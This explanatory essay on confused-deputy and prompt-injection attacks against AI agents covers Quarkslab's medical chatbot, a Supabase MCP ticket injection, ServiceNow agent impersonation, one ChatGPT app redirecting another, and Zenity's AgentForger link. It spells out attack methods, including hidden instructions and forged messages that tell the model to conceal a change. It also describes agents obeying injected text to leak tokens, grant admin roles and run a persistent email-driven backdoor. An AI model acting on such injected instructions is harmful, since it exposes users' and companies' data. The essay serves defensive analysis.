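Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorisation, the requirement that instructions come from an authorised source. But their formula for it tests only whether the source has logged in, and the employee has. Data isolation, another requirement in their framework, seems to fit better. It permits information to move only between sources and destinations that R connects, and R has no entry allowing salaries to move from the HR database to this employee.

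*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the failure in almost the same way: someone without a privilege sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses its own privilege as a consequence. Unlike the previous definition, it treats a privilege as an object plus a right, so it can describe someone who may read a record but not change it. It also doesn't require the requester to have logged in.

### A medical assistant that accepted any patient number

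The security company Quarkslab built a small, deliberately flawed medical assistant to show how this happens in code. A patient, John Doe, logs in and asks a chatbot about his medical history. The chatbot runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from early 2024, and can call a tool that retrieves records by patient number. The model supplies that number, which is 1 for Doe.

Doe asked for the history of patient 2. The model wrote a tool call with the number 2, and the tool fetched that record without checking who was logged in. The application had this information because Doe had to log in to reach the chatbot.

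Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, saying that the model could only access the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But when Doe sent the chatbot a web page that looked like a diabetes study and had a hidden comment with instructions to fetch patient 2's history, the model fetched the record again. Quarkslab doesn't say how many attempts this took, and a newer model might well ignore the comment, but the tool would still return any record a model requested.

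*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which examines agents that query company data, gives a practical reason not to let the model decide what a user may see. Any later change to the prompt could once again expose data the user isn't authorized to access.

Quarkslab offers two repairs, both in the tool. In the first, the tool still takes a patient number but refuses the request if the number doesn't match the identity in the user's session, which the application creates at login and the model can't alter. The second removes the number, so the model can only ask for "the history" and the tool looks up whoever is logged in. The second leaves less room for error; as printed, the first compares a variable that the function never defines. When Quarkslab restored the weaker system prompt and sent the hidden comment again, the repaired tool refused the request.

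OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, had already warned of the flaw in the period of ChatGPT plugins. Its *LLM07* lists plugins that treat everything the model writes as the user's own request and act without further authorisation.

Removing the number works because a patient has one record. A doctor has many patients, so a tool for doctors would have to accept a number and check whether this doctor may see this patient. It would also need a rule for requests that are only partly permitted, such as when a doctor asks for the average blood pressure on a ward where she treats only half the patients. *Beyond Document Retrieval* warns against silently dropping the forbidden half, because the answer would look plausible and be wrong. The agent should refuse, explain what it left out, or ask her to narrow the question.

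Checking each request against the user's rights has another limit. Wang and colleagues describe how a series of permitted queries can together reveal information the user isn't allowed to see. For example, a manager may be allowed to see average salaries but not individual ones. If the manager learns from two permitted queries that a team of five averages £50,000 and that the same team without one member averages £48,000, the manager can calculate that member's salary as 5 × 50,000 − 4 × 48,000 = £58,000.

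### The support ticket and the database key

Supabase provides databases for app developers. Its row-level security lets developers set rules for which rows each user can see, so that customers can read their own support tickets but not other people's. A credential called the service_role key bypasses those rules. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a demonstration by General Analysis researchers in which an agent used this key.

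An attacker poses as a customer and files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. Later, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server with service_role access. It reads the ticket, follows the instructions, and copies the contents of a private table of integration tokens into a new message on the same ticket, where the attacker can read them.

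The developer was presumably entitled to read that table. If the developer is the user, the case doesn't meet the condition set by Siu and colleagues and counts as indirect prompt injection. It does meet the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* if the customer is the requester and a support ticket counts as a request. The distinction affects the repair, because a check like the one Quarkslab added, applied to the developer's session, would have let the query through.

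A Supabase engineer responded to the demonstration on Hacker News. Supabase had already begun encouraging read-only access in its documentation and wrapping query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer said the published attacks had stopped working, even against less capable models, but called these measures mitigations and said prompt injection was generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis hadn't followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

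Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) said that guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It advised developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, meaning the live data of real customers. Supabase acknowledged that many people who build apps with AI tools have no separate test database. It also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

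Supabase objected to the claim that its MCP server "bypasses" row-level security. It said the rules remained fully enforced, although the server might operate at a higher privilege, as it did here. Both descriptions can be true because the database correctly applied its rules to a key they exempt, though the distinction would not matter to the customer whose data leaked.

Read-only access would have blocked this theft, since the agent had to write the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still recommends it in the documentation for its MCP server. The server now runs these queries as a database user that can't write. That is a firmer limit than a warning to the model, but as with ChatGPT's connectors, the data could still leave by another route if the agent had one.

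### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

Quarkslab's fix depends on the application knowing who the user is. ServiceNow's software, which many large organisations use for help desks and internal records, had a flaw in how it identified users. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025.

People can use ServiceNow's chatbot from outside services such as Slack. The outside service proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then matches the person chatting to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow extended this system to AI agents, it shipped the new connections with the same secret for every customer and matched people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone with the secret could therefore impersonate any user whose email address they knew, without a password or the usual second login step.

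Costello considered these mistakes fairly minor by themselves. An impostor could send a message to support staff, for example, but couldn't see the reply. The AI agents made them much worse. The older chatbot followed fixed paths set by developers, but an impostor could now use the same channel to give an agent a goal in plain language. ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table. Without an account, Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new user and give it administrator rights. He didn't need to see the agent's replies, because the agent itself passed the new account's details from the first step to the second.

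This gave an outsider potential access to nearly everything an organisation kept in ServiceNow, including health and financial records. ServiceNow did check the requesting user's permissions, but it checked those of the administrator whose address Costello had supplied. The medical assistant similarly accepted a patient number from the model.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report, and removed the example agent. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company had updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to partners and to customers who host their own. It reported no evidence of exploitation. NIST's public record, *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and its classification of the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits the example agent better than the impersonation.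 Costello, writing for a company that sells protection against such flaws, called this one the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

### The user's identity or the agent's own

If an agent acts under the user's identity, the HR database will refuse an employee who asks for everyone's salary, whatever the model requests. This is a strong reason to prefer that design, and the agent also needs no standing key to everyone's data. Supabase was moving in this direction in September 2025, when it listed plans for an MCP server that would use the permissions and row-level rules developers had already set.

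Costello also found an attack that this does not prevent. By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever starts them. According to AppOmni, Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, then filed a ticket as that user with instructions in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent called a second agent that could read and update records. The two agents copied the contents of a ticket the low-privilege user couldn't open into the ticket that user had filed. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, agents assigned the malicious user roles, including administrator.

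The agents never exceeded the administrator's rights, so checking those rights couldn't have stopped them. If someone with few permissions had opened the same ticket, the instructions could have done much less. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk (The Hacker News, 2025). The reply is a defensible description of the identity model, since the agents did run as the person who started them, but a less convincing defence of the defaults, which put agents deployed to the same channel on one team and let them recruit each other, often without the customer realising.

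An agent with its own account can be safer, provided the account has narrow permissions. If a ticket-sorting agent can only read the current ticket and set its category, it gains no further access when an administrator starts it. But an agent that serves many people tends to need an account with enough access for all of them, which brings back the salary problem.

Such accounts can also stay open after they are no longer needed. Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of those still enabled hadn't run for 60 days, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). These dormant agents still had their credentials, and about a quarter of them would start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation, so the person asking might have no rights at all. Some agents could also pass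 tasks to other agents, which ran under separate credentials and returned results the first agent couldn't have obtained itself. Arrakis sells security for agents and studied only its own customers, and some agents run just once a quarter, so the share that companies have abandoned is probably lower than 76%.

Companies don't have to choose one identity or the other. A service can require both to have permission:

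allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights

The salary request fails because the employee lacks permission, and a ticket-sorting agent with narrow permissions gains no others when an administrator uses it. Surapani and colleagues say both limits are needed because a user may ask for something the company forbids, and the company may connect tools that a particular user shouldn't reach. To enforce both, the service needs the user's and the agent's identities, but a request under a service account normally carries only one.

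Even when an agent is limited to the rights it shares with its user, an outsider can exploit any of those rights through text the agent reads. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on Supabase proposed that whenever the agent reads someone's text, it should also be limited to the rights that person has. That would have stopped both ticket attacks, because neither the customer nor the low-ranking ServiceNow user could read the data they were after. It would also make many useful agents impossible. For example, an assistant that opened an email from a stranger would lose access to the user's mailbox, because the stranger has no access to it. The commenter allowed an exception for text that a simpler program had cleaned first, but still expected the scheme to be "hell" to get right.

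## One ChatGPT app steering another in 2026

The Hacker News commenter's scheme works only if the agent has a record of who wrote each piece of text it reads. ChatGPT keeps no such record for connected apps, according to *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin's 2026 study of the marketplace that came after plugins. The researchers used this gap to make one app change what ChatGPT asked another app to do. The hostile text came from an app the user had chosen to connect, rather than from a web page as in Rehberger's 2023 attacks.

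### The growth of the app catalogue

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT apps in October 2025 and opened submissions to outside developers on 17 December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Wang, Jha and Lin counted 122 apps that month and 888 by May 2026. The May count was about twice the number of plugins Rehberger had found in the plugin store in mid-2023.

Other counts from the months between are consistent with rapid growth. SBC News (2026) reported in mid-February that one tracker listed 169 apps in the UK and 187 in the US, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) put the number above 300 at the end of March. The three sources may define "app" differently. The 888 include 32 integrations that OpenAI runs itself, mostly for services such as Gmail, GitHub and Slack, and 29 of the 32 require OAuth.

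The size of the catalogue is a poor measure of how much people use it. Bloomberg Law described a slow start, with apps hidden away and partner companies limiting what the apps could do. The attack requires a user to have connected both a malicious app and a useful one, and the study doesn't estimate how many people have several apps connected at once.

### One conversation for every app

An app consists of a server that offers tools through MCP and often a widget (a small interface, such as a map or a form, inside the chat). When the model calls an app's tool, the result generally enters the same context as the user's messages and the results from every other app. The model can give the user's words more weight than a tool's output, but nothing in the context separates one app's content from another's.

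OpenAI had a good reason to let ChatGPT combine results from different apps. It lets a user plan a trip with a flight app and a calendar app, or compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app.

A widget can also post a message into the conversation for the model to answer, and the app's developer decides what the message contains. A travel app might use this to request a summary of the itinerary so far. Wang, Jha and Lin found the function in 75 of the 888 apps, but it is available to all of them.

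An app can't call another app's tools directly. The researchers tried this, using the exact names the second app had registered, and got an error every time. The model is the deputy because it can call the tools of every connected app. The second app isn't confused, since it receives a normal request from ChatGPT and carries it out. If the direct calls had worked, the flaw would have been worse, but not a confused-deputy problem, because the malicious app would not have needed the model.

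Users who connect an app have little reason to expect that it may affect how ChatGPT uses their other apps. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT would prompt users when they connected an app so that they understood what data the developer might receive. Users could accept that warning about data without realising that the app may also influence ChatGPT's use of other apps.

### A trip to Tokyo

In the study's example, a user planning a trip to Tokyo has connected two apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and a legitimate one that searches for hotels. The user asks the first app for viewpoints near Tokyo and gets a genuine list. The app also posts a message into the conversation saying that the user is really going to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. The message includes an instruction to reply with only a pleasantry, so that the model doesn't mention the change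 of plan.

Later, the user asks for hotels. The model works from the whole conversation, which now contains what looks like a correction to the destination, so it calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location. The hotel app returns hotels in Osaka.

A traveller who reads the addresses would probably notice that the hotels are wrong. The same method could in principle alter a number passed to a financial calculator or keep a warning out of an answer, and either change would be much harder to spot. Wang, Jha and Lin expect a user who does notice a problem to blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made the mistake by itself. That seems likely, because the attractions app ran earlier and is not visibly involved when the wrong hotels appear.

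In another version, the researchers used the message to instruct the model to call the hotel app immediately, with details chosen by the attacker, without waiting for the user to ask for a hotel. This could do more harm if the tool made bookings or sent messages, but an unrequested action is easier to notice than a wrong answer to a real request.

### What the tests showed

Wang, Jha and Lin wrote both apps, ran them in their own accounts and never published them. They tested six models that ChatGPT offered in May 2026, from the older o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and opened several new conversations for each model and attack version. They counted the waiting version as a success if the model called the hotel app with Osaka as the city, and the immediate version as a success if the model called the hotel app without the user requesting it.

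Both versions succeeded on all six models. Five models received the app's message as tool output. GPT-5.2 Thinking received it as though the user had typed it, so the researchers reworded it as a user's correction to their own plans. They consider this the easier case for an attacker, since a forged correction then looks the same as a real one. The researchers also describe undocumented options that could give an app's message higher priority and hide it from the user, but the attack didn't depend on them.

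These results show that the attack was possible on every model tested, but not how reliable it was. The study gives each model a tick but doesn't report how many conversations the researchers ran or how many attempts failed. The researchers describe the waiting version as the more reliable of the two, but the published results can't confirm this because both versions have the same ticks.

The hotel app's only tool searches for hotels, so even an unrequested call changed nothing in the user's account. The researchers write that a malicious app can cause consequential actions through apps it doesn't control, which may be true, but a hotel search doesn't demonstrate it. A tool that booked a room would probably need the user's confirmation, since OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that ChatGPT requires it before changing anything in an outside service. According to OpenAI's *Plugin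 UI changelog*, users have been able to choose since June whether apps ask every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. A hotel search would presumably run without confirmation under the second and third settings.

Wang, Jha and Lin list other uses of the same channel that they did not test. An app might get the model to leak another app's results, display a fake message from OpenAI, refuse to use a competitor's app, or store a hostile instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The memory attack is credible because Radware had already planted such an instruction through a shared file. A developer would have an obvious commercial motive for sabotaging a competitor, but not for sending tourists to the wrong city.

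The study reports no attack on real users. The researchers analysed the code of published widgets, but this can't rule out an attack, because a widget may fetch the text of its message from the developer's server while it runs. They believe theirs is the first documented confused-deputy attack on a commercial platform that hosts many apps, though Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT plugins three years earlier seem to be earlier examples. The new attack differs from Rehberger's in that the attacker is another developer on the platform and the message can take effect several turns after it arrives.

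### What store review can miss

A malicious app has to pass OpenAI's review to reach users through the public catalogue, and both versions of the attack would break OpenAI's rules. The company's *Plugin guidelines*, which now cover these apps, prohibit text that manipulates how the model chooses or uses other developers' tools. They also bar developers from concealing an app's behaviour or telling the model to call another app to finish a task.

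Enforcing those rules is harder, because a reviewer sees only part of an app. ChatGPT keeps a reviewed copy of each tool's name and description, according to a reply to jbrodriguez in the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. Another thread, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, explains that the reviewed version also includes the widget's template. But the tools run on the developer's live server, as *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out. A developer could therefore get an app through review and later have the server supply a different message for the widget to post, much as a 2023 plugin's developer could change its code after approval.

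Wang, Jha and Lin add that reading the code wouldn't necessarily help, because the same code can post a malicious message or a request for a summary. Only the wording differs, and in some apps the wording doesn't exist until the app runs. They also note that OpenAI has not published security criteria for its reviewers comparable to those of Apple or Google.

OpenAI appears to have loosened its review of app updates since the forum replies. According to its submission instructions, ChatGPT now picks up changes to a published app's server automatically, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. The remaining protection depends on what those checks test for.

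If a malicious app gets into the directory, OpenAI can disable it immediately, remove it and notify the administrators of affected companies. But OpenAI has to identify the app first, and a user who blames the hotel app will report the wrong developer.

### Would separate contexts fix the problem?

Wang, Jha and Lin argue that the problem comes from ChatGPT's architecture, in which apps share a context, and not from any one function. They compare ChatGPT with Android, which gives each app its own identity and memory and checks permissions when one app asks another for data. ChatGPT has no equivalent barrier between apps inside a conversation.

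Under their proposal, ChatGPT would open a separate context each time it used an app and start it with a summary of what the app needed to know. Anything the app wrote would stay in that context. When the app finished, the main model would inspect the result before adding it to the user's conversation. In the Tokyo example, the message about Osaka would stay in the attractions app's context, and only the list of viewpoints would reach the user's conversation.

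The researchers say that this would make the attack "impossible by construction", except for whatever passes through that inspection. They concede that the exception is large, because the attractions app could put its claim about Osaka in the list of viewpoints. Android can check who sent a message, and whether they had permission, without acting on what the message says, but a model has to read the text to judge it, and a hostile instruction takes effect by being read. Wang, Jha and Lin conclude that no known technique can remove this remaining risk.

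That conclusion rests partly on a mathematical result that for any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, there is a prompt that will bring it out. This rules out a guarantee against such behaviour, but it doesn't establish how hard the prompt would be to find, or whether an attacker could fit it into a list of viewpoints that has to look normal.

Apps could also return some of their data in structured fields instead of free text. OpenAI's *Reference* tells developers to declare the exact structure of the data a tool returns, so that software can validate it. If a field can contain only a number, an app can't use it to deliver an instruction. A hotel's name or a guest's review could still contain one, so structured results would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

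The study's tests give mixed support to the architectural claim. The researchers tried ten routes by which an app might influence GPT-5.5 Thinking. Besides posted messages, tool descriptions worked, as did a suggested reply that the user had to send. Ordinary tool results failed because ChatGPT's software removed some of the text before the model saw it, and the model resisted every version of the rest that they tried. The researchers argue that removing the function for posting messages would achieve little because tool results would let an app influence the model just as well, but this was not true of the newest model they tested.

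A narrower fix might therefore have stopped much of what the researchers demonstrated. They say removing the function would break a substantial fraction of apps, but it appears in only 8.4% of them. OpenAI could also keep the function and label each message with the name of the app that sent it, which the study recommends as a short-term measure. Still, resistance to hostile tool results is only a tendency of one model, and different wording might overcome it. The same attack would then work through tool results, because the apps share a context.

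Separate contexts would also have drawbacks. The researchers say that isolating each app would make it impossible to compare results across apps. Their own design would still allow this, because the main conversation would receive every result and the model could compare them there. But each app would work from a summary that might leave out something it needed. One app could see another's content only with the user's permission, so anyone using several apps for one task would face more permission requests. OpenAI would also have to change how it trains its models, reviews apps and presents them in ChatGPT.

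### OpenAI's response

Wang, Jha and Lin reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, then classified it as outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform weakness. The researchers say the programme had categories for attacks that steal data and for problems with model training, but none for one app misdirecting another. In May, they found the message-posting function unchanged.

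OpenAI's June security white paper covers something very similar, though it doesn't answer the study. Some widgets send the model what OpenAI calls a "whisper", a message that tells it what the user has selected but doesn't appear as a turn in the conversation. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether whispers use the function that the researchers tested. OpenAI says that it monitors whispers and treats them as untrusted input, and that they can't gain new access or carry out an action directly. The same was true of the message about Osaka, since the attractions app never gained access to the hotel app and the model made the call for it.

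The white paper also describes limits companies can place on the details of a tool call, such as allowing email only to their own domain. But such a limit would have to allow a hotel search in Osaka, because Osaka is a valid location.

OpenAI's list of changes to app interfaces, which runs to August 2026, doesn't mention separating apps from one another, though OpenAI could have made such a change on its servers without announcing it. One announced change gives developers more influence over the model. Since May, ChatGPT has read general instructions that an app's server sends when it connects, and used them to understand how tools work together.

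Users may now be able to see the messages that apps post. OpenAI's documentation still includes the function for posting them, but it recommends that new apps use a standard interface shared with other companies' products wherever that interface offers an equivalent. In *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*, a developer complains that messages sent through the newer interface appear in the chat, where they were previously invisible. OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the thread. If the developer is right, the user planning a trip to Tokyo could see the message about Osaka before asking for hotels. Another participant suggests that developers keep the visible message short and have the model fetch the rest from their server. A malicious developer could do the same, but the hostile text would then arrive in a tool result, and GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted such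 text in the researchers' tests.

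## A link that built an agent on an employee's account: AgentForger

The attractions app in the Tokyo example misled ChatGPT only within one conversation. In July 2026 Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, disclosed AgentForger, a flaw with a more lasting effect. An employee who clicked a link to ChatGPT's own website could end up with a new AI agent on their account that had access to their email and files and followed instructions from whoever wrote the link. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in June.

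The flaw affected workspace agents, a feature that OpenAI launched on 22 April 2026 for companies and educational institutions. An employee describes a job, and ChatGPT builds an agent to do it with apps such as Gmail and Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that collects data every Friday, draws charts and writes a summary. The agents run on OpenAI's servers, so they can work while the employee is away.

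### What happened after the click

According to Zenity Labs, an employee building an agent normally explains the job, reviews the proposed configuration, connects any apps the agent needs, decides which actions require approval, tests the agent and publishes it. Zenity found that a link could carry instructions for the agent builder, which began to act on them as soon as the page opened. The employee didn't have to type anything or press a button.

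The employee was already logged in to ChatGPT, so the instructions ran in the employee's session. The builder created an agent, attached the employee's connected accounts, gave it a schedule and made it live. The instructions could also change the settings that determine when an agent must ask for approval.

The builder then ran the agent in preview mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes the preview as a way to try an agent on a sample request. In Zenity's test, the preview acted on the employee's real accounts.

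The builder was the confused deputy. It had authority to set up agents for the employee and used that authority for the attacker, whose text arrived where the employee's request would normally be. The new agent was not confused in the same way, because it followed its configuration exactly. OpenAI said in its launch post that built-in safeguards would help agents keep to the user's instructions when they encountered prompt injection, but such safeguards offer little protection when the attacker wrote those instructions.

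### Old consent for a new agent

For the attack to work, the employee had to click the link while logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents, and have already connected at least one app, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive.

No new consent screen appeared because the employee had already connected Outlook. An employee who connects Outlook so that ChatGPT can answer questions about email consents once, and the grant stays in force. The builder attached that existing connection to the new agent. Outlook presumably received requests from the same application, for the same user and with the same scope as before, so the existing grant covered them.

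The MCP proxies described earlier had a similar weakness, since an outside service treated consent for one client as consent for another. OpenAI designed workspace agents to reuse existing connections, so an employee who builds three agents doesn't have to log in to Outlook three times. But agreeing to let ChatGPT read email during a conversation is different from agreeing to let an agent read it every few minutes with nobody present. An ordinary OAuth scope doesn't record that difference, so only ChatGPT could have prompted the employee about it.

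A company's existing approval rules might not have helped either. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that the settings for when ChatGPT asks before using an app apply only to conversations. Whoever builds a workspace agent makes those choices for it. If the settings already worked this way in June, a company could have required approval every time ChatGPT used email in a conversation, and that rule would not have applied to agents.

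### Orders through the employee's inbox

The agent ran on a schedule, which gave the attacker continuing access instead of a single batch of data. Every five minutes, it checked the employee's mailbox for messages from the attacker, used the connected apps to carry out the assignment in each one, and emailed back the results. The attacker needed only the employee's email address for this, not a password. (The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* says at the start that the agent checked the attacker's inbox, but in Zenity's account it was the victim's.)

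ZombieAgent had used email in a similar way, but ChatGPT looked for the attacker's message only when the user wrote something. The AgentForger agent kept checking for the attacker's messages even if the employee never opened ChatGPT again. The attacker could also read one set of results before deciding what to request next.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes the results of several such assignments. The agent mapped the organisation's people, roles and current projects. It found a company-wide list of employees' pay and a board presentation about missed revenue and planned job cuts. It retrieved a password from Slack and sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name with a link to a fake login page. The researchers presented the password search as a legitimate exercise, which suggests that a plain request might have failed.

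Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), refers to a dozen test scenarios but doesn't report how many attempts failed. It also claims that internal phishing messages created more compromised agents. This claim has less support than the others because the two technical posts describe phishing messages but no second agent.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes the agent as completely invisible to the victim's organisation, which seems too strong. The link opened the builder in the employee's browser, and the attacker's messages arrived in the employee's mailbox. ChatGPT also lists the agents each person has built. Still, an employee who closed the page and ignored a few odd emails could easily have missed these signs.

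### Two causes and one known fix

Zenity's technical account gives two root causes. First, the builder accepted a state-changing request from a link, meaning a request that alters the account instead of just displaying a page. Second, natural-language instructions could change security settings, so text meant to describe an agent's job could also weaken its safeguards. The press release mentions only the link.

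The only fix Zenity reports is that OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions. Zenity doesn't say whether OpenAI also restricted the builder's ability to change security settings.

OpenAI's help page still lists an option that lets an agent change things in some apps without asking. The option makes sense because a scheduled agent is less useful if someone has to approve each step. The risk depends on who can select it and how. OpenAI says that when an employee asks the builder in plain language to limit an agent, for instance to emailing a single domain, the builder drafts a rule that the employee reviews before it takes effect. The page doesn't describe a similar safeguard for loosening the approval settings.

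If the builder can still change those settings on written instructions alone, hostile text might have the same effect by another route, such as a file that an employee gives the builder to work from. Zenity doesn't report testing the file route.

Protecting the settings without fixing the link would have helped only partly. The link could still have created an agent that read the mailbox, because by default only actions that change something need the employee's approval. The agent would have needed that approval before sending any email.

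Other assistants have also accepted instructions from links. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a link that could take over a session in the consumer version of Copilot and extract data, even if the user had connected no other accounts. Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a later flaw called SearchLeak, which could expose email, calendar entries and stored files after one click in the business version of Copilot. Both attacks misused an assistant the victim already had, whereas AgentForger created a new one.

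### Comparison with an ordinary forged request

Zenity classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery. Its single forged request created a lasting agent that could accept new assignments and work out how to complete them across several apps. A forged bank transfer, by comparison, moves money once, and the attacker has to forge another request to move more. Other forged requests can also have lasting effects, such as adding a forwarding rule to a mailbox, but that rule could only forward mail.

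The usual defence, a secret value in the site's own forms, might not have stopped this attack. AgentForger's link opened OpenAI's real page, which submitted the instructions itself and would probably have included any secret value too. OpenAI had to either make the page wait for the employee to submit the instructions or stop accepting instructions from links, and it did the latter.

### OpenAI's account of the controls

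OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (29 April 2026) described the product's controls about five weeks before Zenity reported the flaw, and the two companies' accounts largely agree. OpenAI wrote that actions that change something in an app require human approval by default, but that the person who builds an agent can change this. Its launch post told customers "you stay in control" of an agent's tools and approvals. That was true only if the builder's instructions came from the employee. Zenity calls AgentForger an "agent trust failure" because the platform assumed that the user had intentionally created, approved and scheduled the agent.

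A company's administrator controls were harder to bypass, because the link acted with an ordinary employee's authority. Administrators could decide who could build agents and which apps and actions those agents could use. If they had also restricted email to the company's own domain, the agent should have been unable to email its results to an outsider, although the attacker might have found another way to get them out. Zenity doesn't report testing the attack against such a rule.

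OpenAI's overview also says that its Compliance API provides every agent's full configuration, a log of every change and a record of every run. A forged agent should have appeared there along with the attacker's instructions. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, that existing security controls "were never built to see it". Zenity has a commercial interest in that claim, since it uses AgentForger to promote the software it sells, which lists a company's agents and flags risky settings. Its concern is still reasonable, because a log entry showing that an employee built an agent to handle email would look like normal use.

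### Exposure, timeline and evidence of attacks

Zenity said that every organisation using workspace agents with connected apps was exposed until the fix. Probably fewer employees were at risk than that implies, because OpenAI had left the feature off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. Administrators could also let people use agents without letting them build any, which presumably protected those employees from the link.

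Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for other companies. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, just under seven weeks after it launched workspace agents. Zenity published its findings on 23 July.

OpenAI fixed AgentForger much faster than ZombieAgent, probably because AgentForger relied on a familiar kind of web flaw, which OpenAI could fix without making a model better at recognising hostile text.

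Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited AgentForger, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports the same. Zenity had no obvious reason to play down attacks, since a real victim would have helped its sales pitch. But Zenity couldn't search OpenAI's records, and it doesn't say whether OpenAI searched them.

People were already using similar links before Zenity found the flaw. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported many real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in AI assistants' memories through links that contained prompts. These attempts make it more plausible that someone could have tried a link on the agent builder, but they are not evidence that anyone had discovered AgentForger. Removing the instructions from the link would not by itself have deleted any agent that such a link had already created. A company that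 used workspace agents before 8 June would therefore need to check its records for agents that nobody meant to build.

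## How far the damage spreads when an integration is misused

The agent that Zenity forged could search email, Slack and stored files because the employee had already connected all of them to ChatGPT. If the employee had connected only a calendar, the same link would have done much less harm. Security engineers call everything an attacker could read or change through a misused integration its blast radius. A common argument for limiting the blast radius, instead of relying on models to resist attacks, has three premises:

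1. Developers can't reduce the success rate of prompt injection to zero.
2. A hijacked model can use every grant in its session.
3. Grants accumulate, and more and more of them let the model change things.

If these are true, some attack will eventually succeed, and the damage will depend on what the model can access at the time. Operators should therefore limit that access.

### A small chance, repeated all year

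David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated, though this might not apply to a different kind of model. The argument holds as long as injections succeed often enough to matter, given how much outside text an assistant reads.

An invented example shows how low that is. Suppose an assistant reads 200 messages a day from outsiders, one message in 1,000 is hostile, and one hostile message in 100 gets the model to do what the attacker wants. Over a year:

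200 × 365 = 73,000 messages

73,000 ÷ 1,000 = 73 hostile messages

73 ÷ 100 = 0.73 expected successes

If the attempts are independent, the user has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.99⁷³) of suffering at least one successful attack within the year, even though only one message in 100,000 leads to one.

The expected number of successes is proportional to each of the three inputs, so a reader who thinks one of them is too high can scale the result down to match. The 720 failed attacks in Anthropic's test of Claude Code are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 73 hostile messages a year would lead to 0.29 expected successes and a 25% chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but testers would need roughly 22,000 independent attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that this user's yearly chance was below 1%.

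Suppose the company can afford only one improvement. It can switch to a model against which a tenth as many attacks succeed, or it can limit the assistant's access so that each successful attack causes a tenth of the loss. If L is the loss from one successful attack with full access, the options compare as follows.

| | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Loss from each success | Expected yearly loss |
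|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.73 | 52% | L | 0.73L |
| Model ten times better | 0.073 | 7% | L | 0.073L |
| Reach ten times smaller | 0.73 | 52% | 0.1L | 0.073L |
| Both | 0.073 | 7% | 0.1L | 0.0073L |

On average, the two improvements are equally valuable, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer limiting reach. This is easy to miss when people present the argument as a case against relying on better models.

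With the better model, 93 years in 100 pass without a successful attack, but a success costs the full L. With the smaller reach, successes are as common as before but each costs less, so the yearly loss varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.085L instead of 0.27L. A company that could absorb several small losses but not one large one should prefer the smaller reach. A company with 1,000 such assistants would expect 73 successes a year even with the better model, so it should plan for what each one costs.

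The company also has more control over what the assistant can access than over how often attacks succeed. An attacker can keep rewording a message, and one new technique could quickly undo a tenfold reduction in the success rate. But better wording doesn't give the assistant access to another mailbox. That access changes when someone on the company's side connects one, and an administrator can check which mailboxes are connected.

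### One token for public and private code

Misuse of a single grant can cause widespread damage if the grant covers things that the service itself keeps separate. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub's official MCP server.

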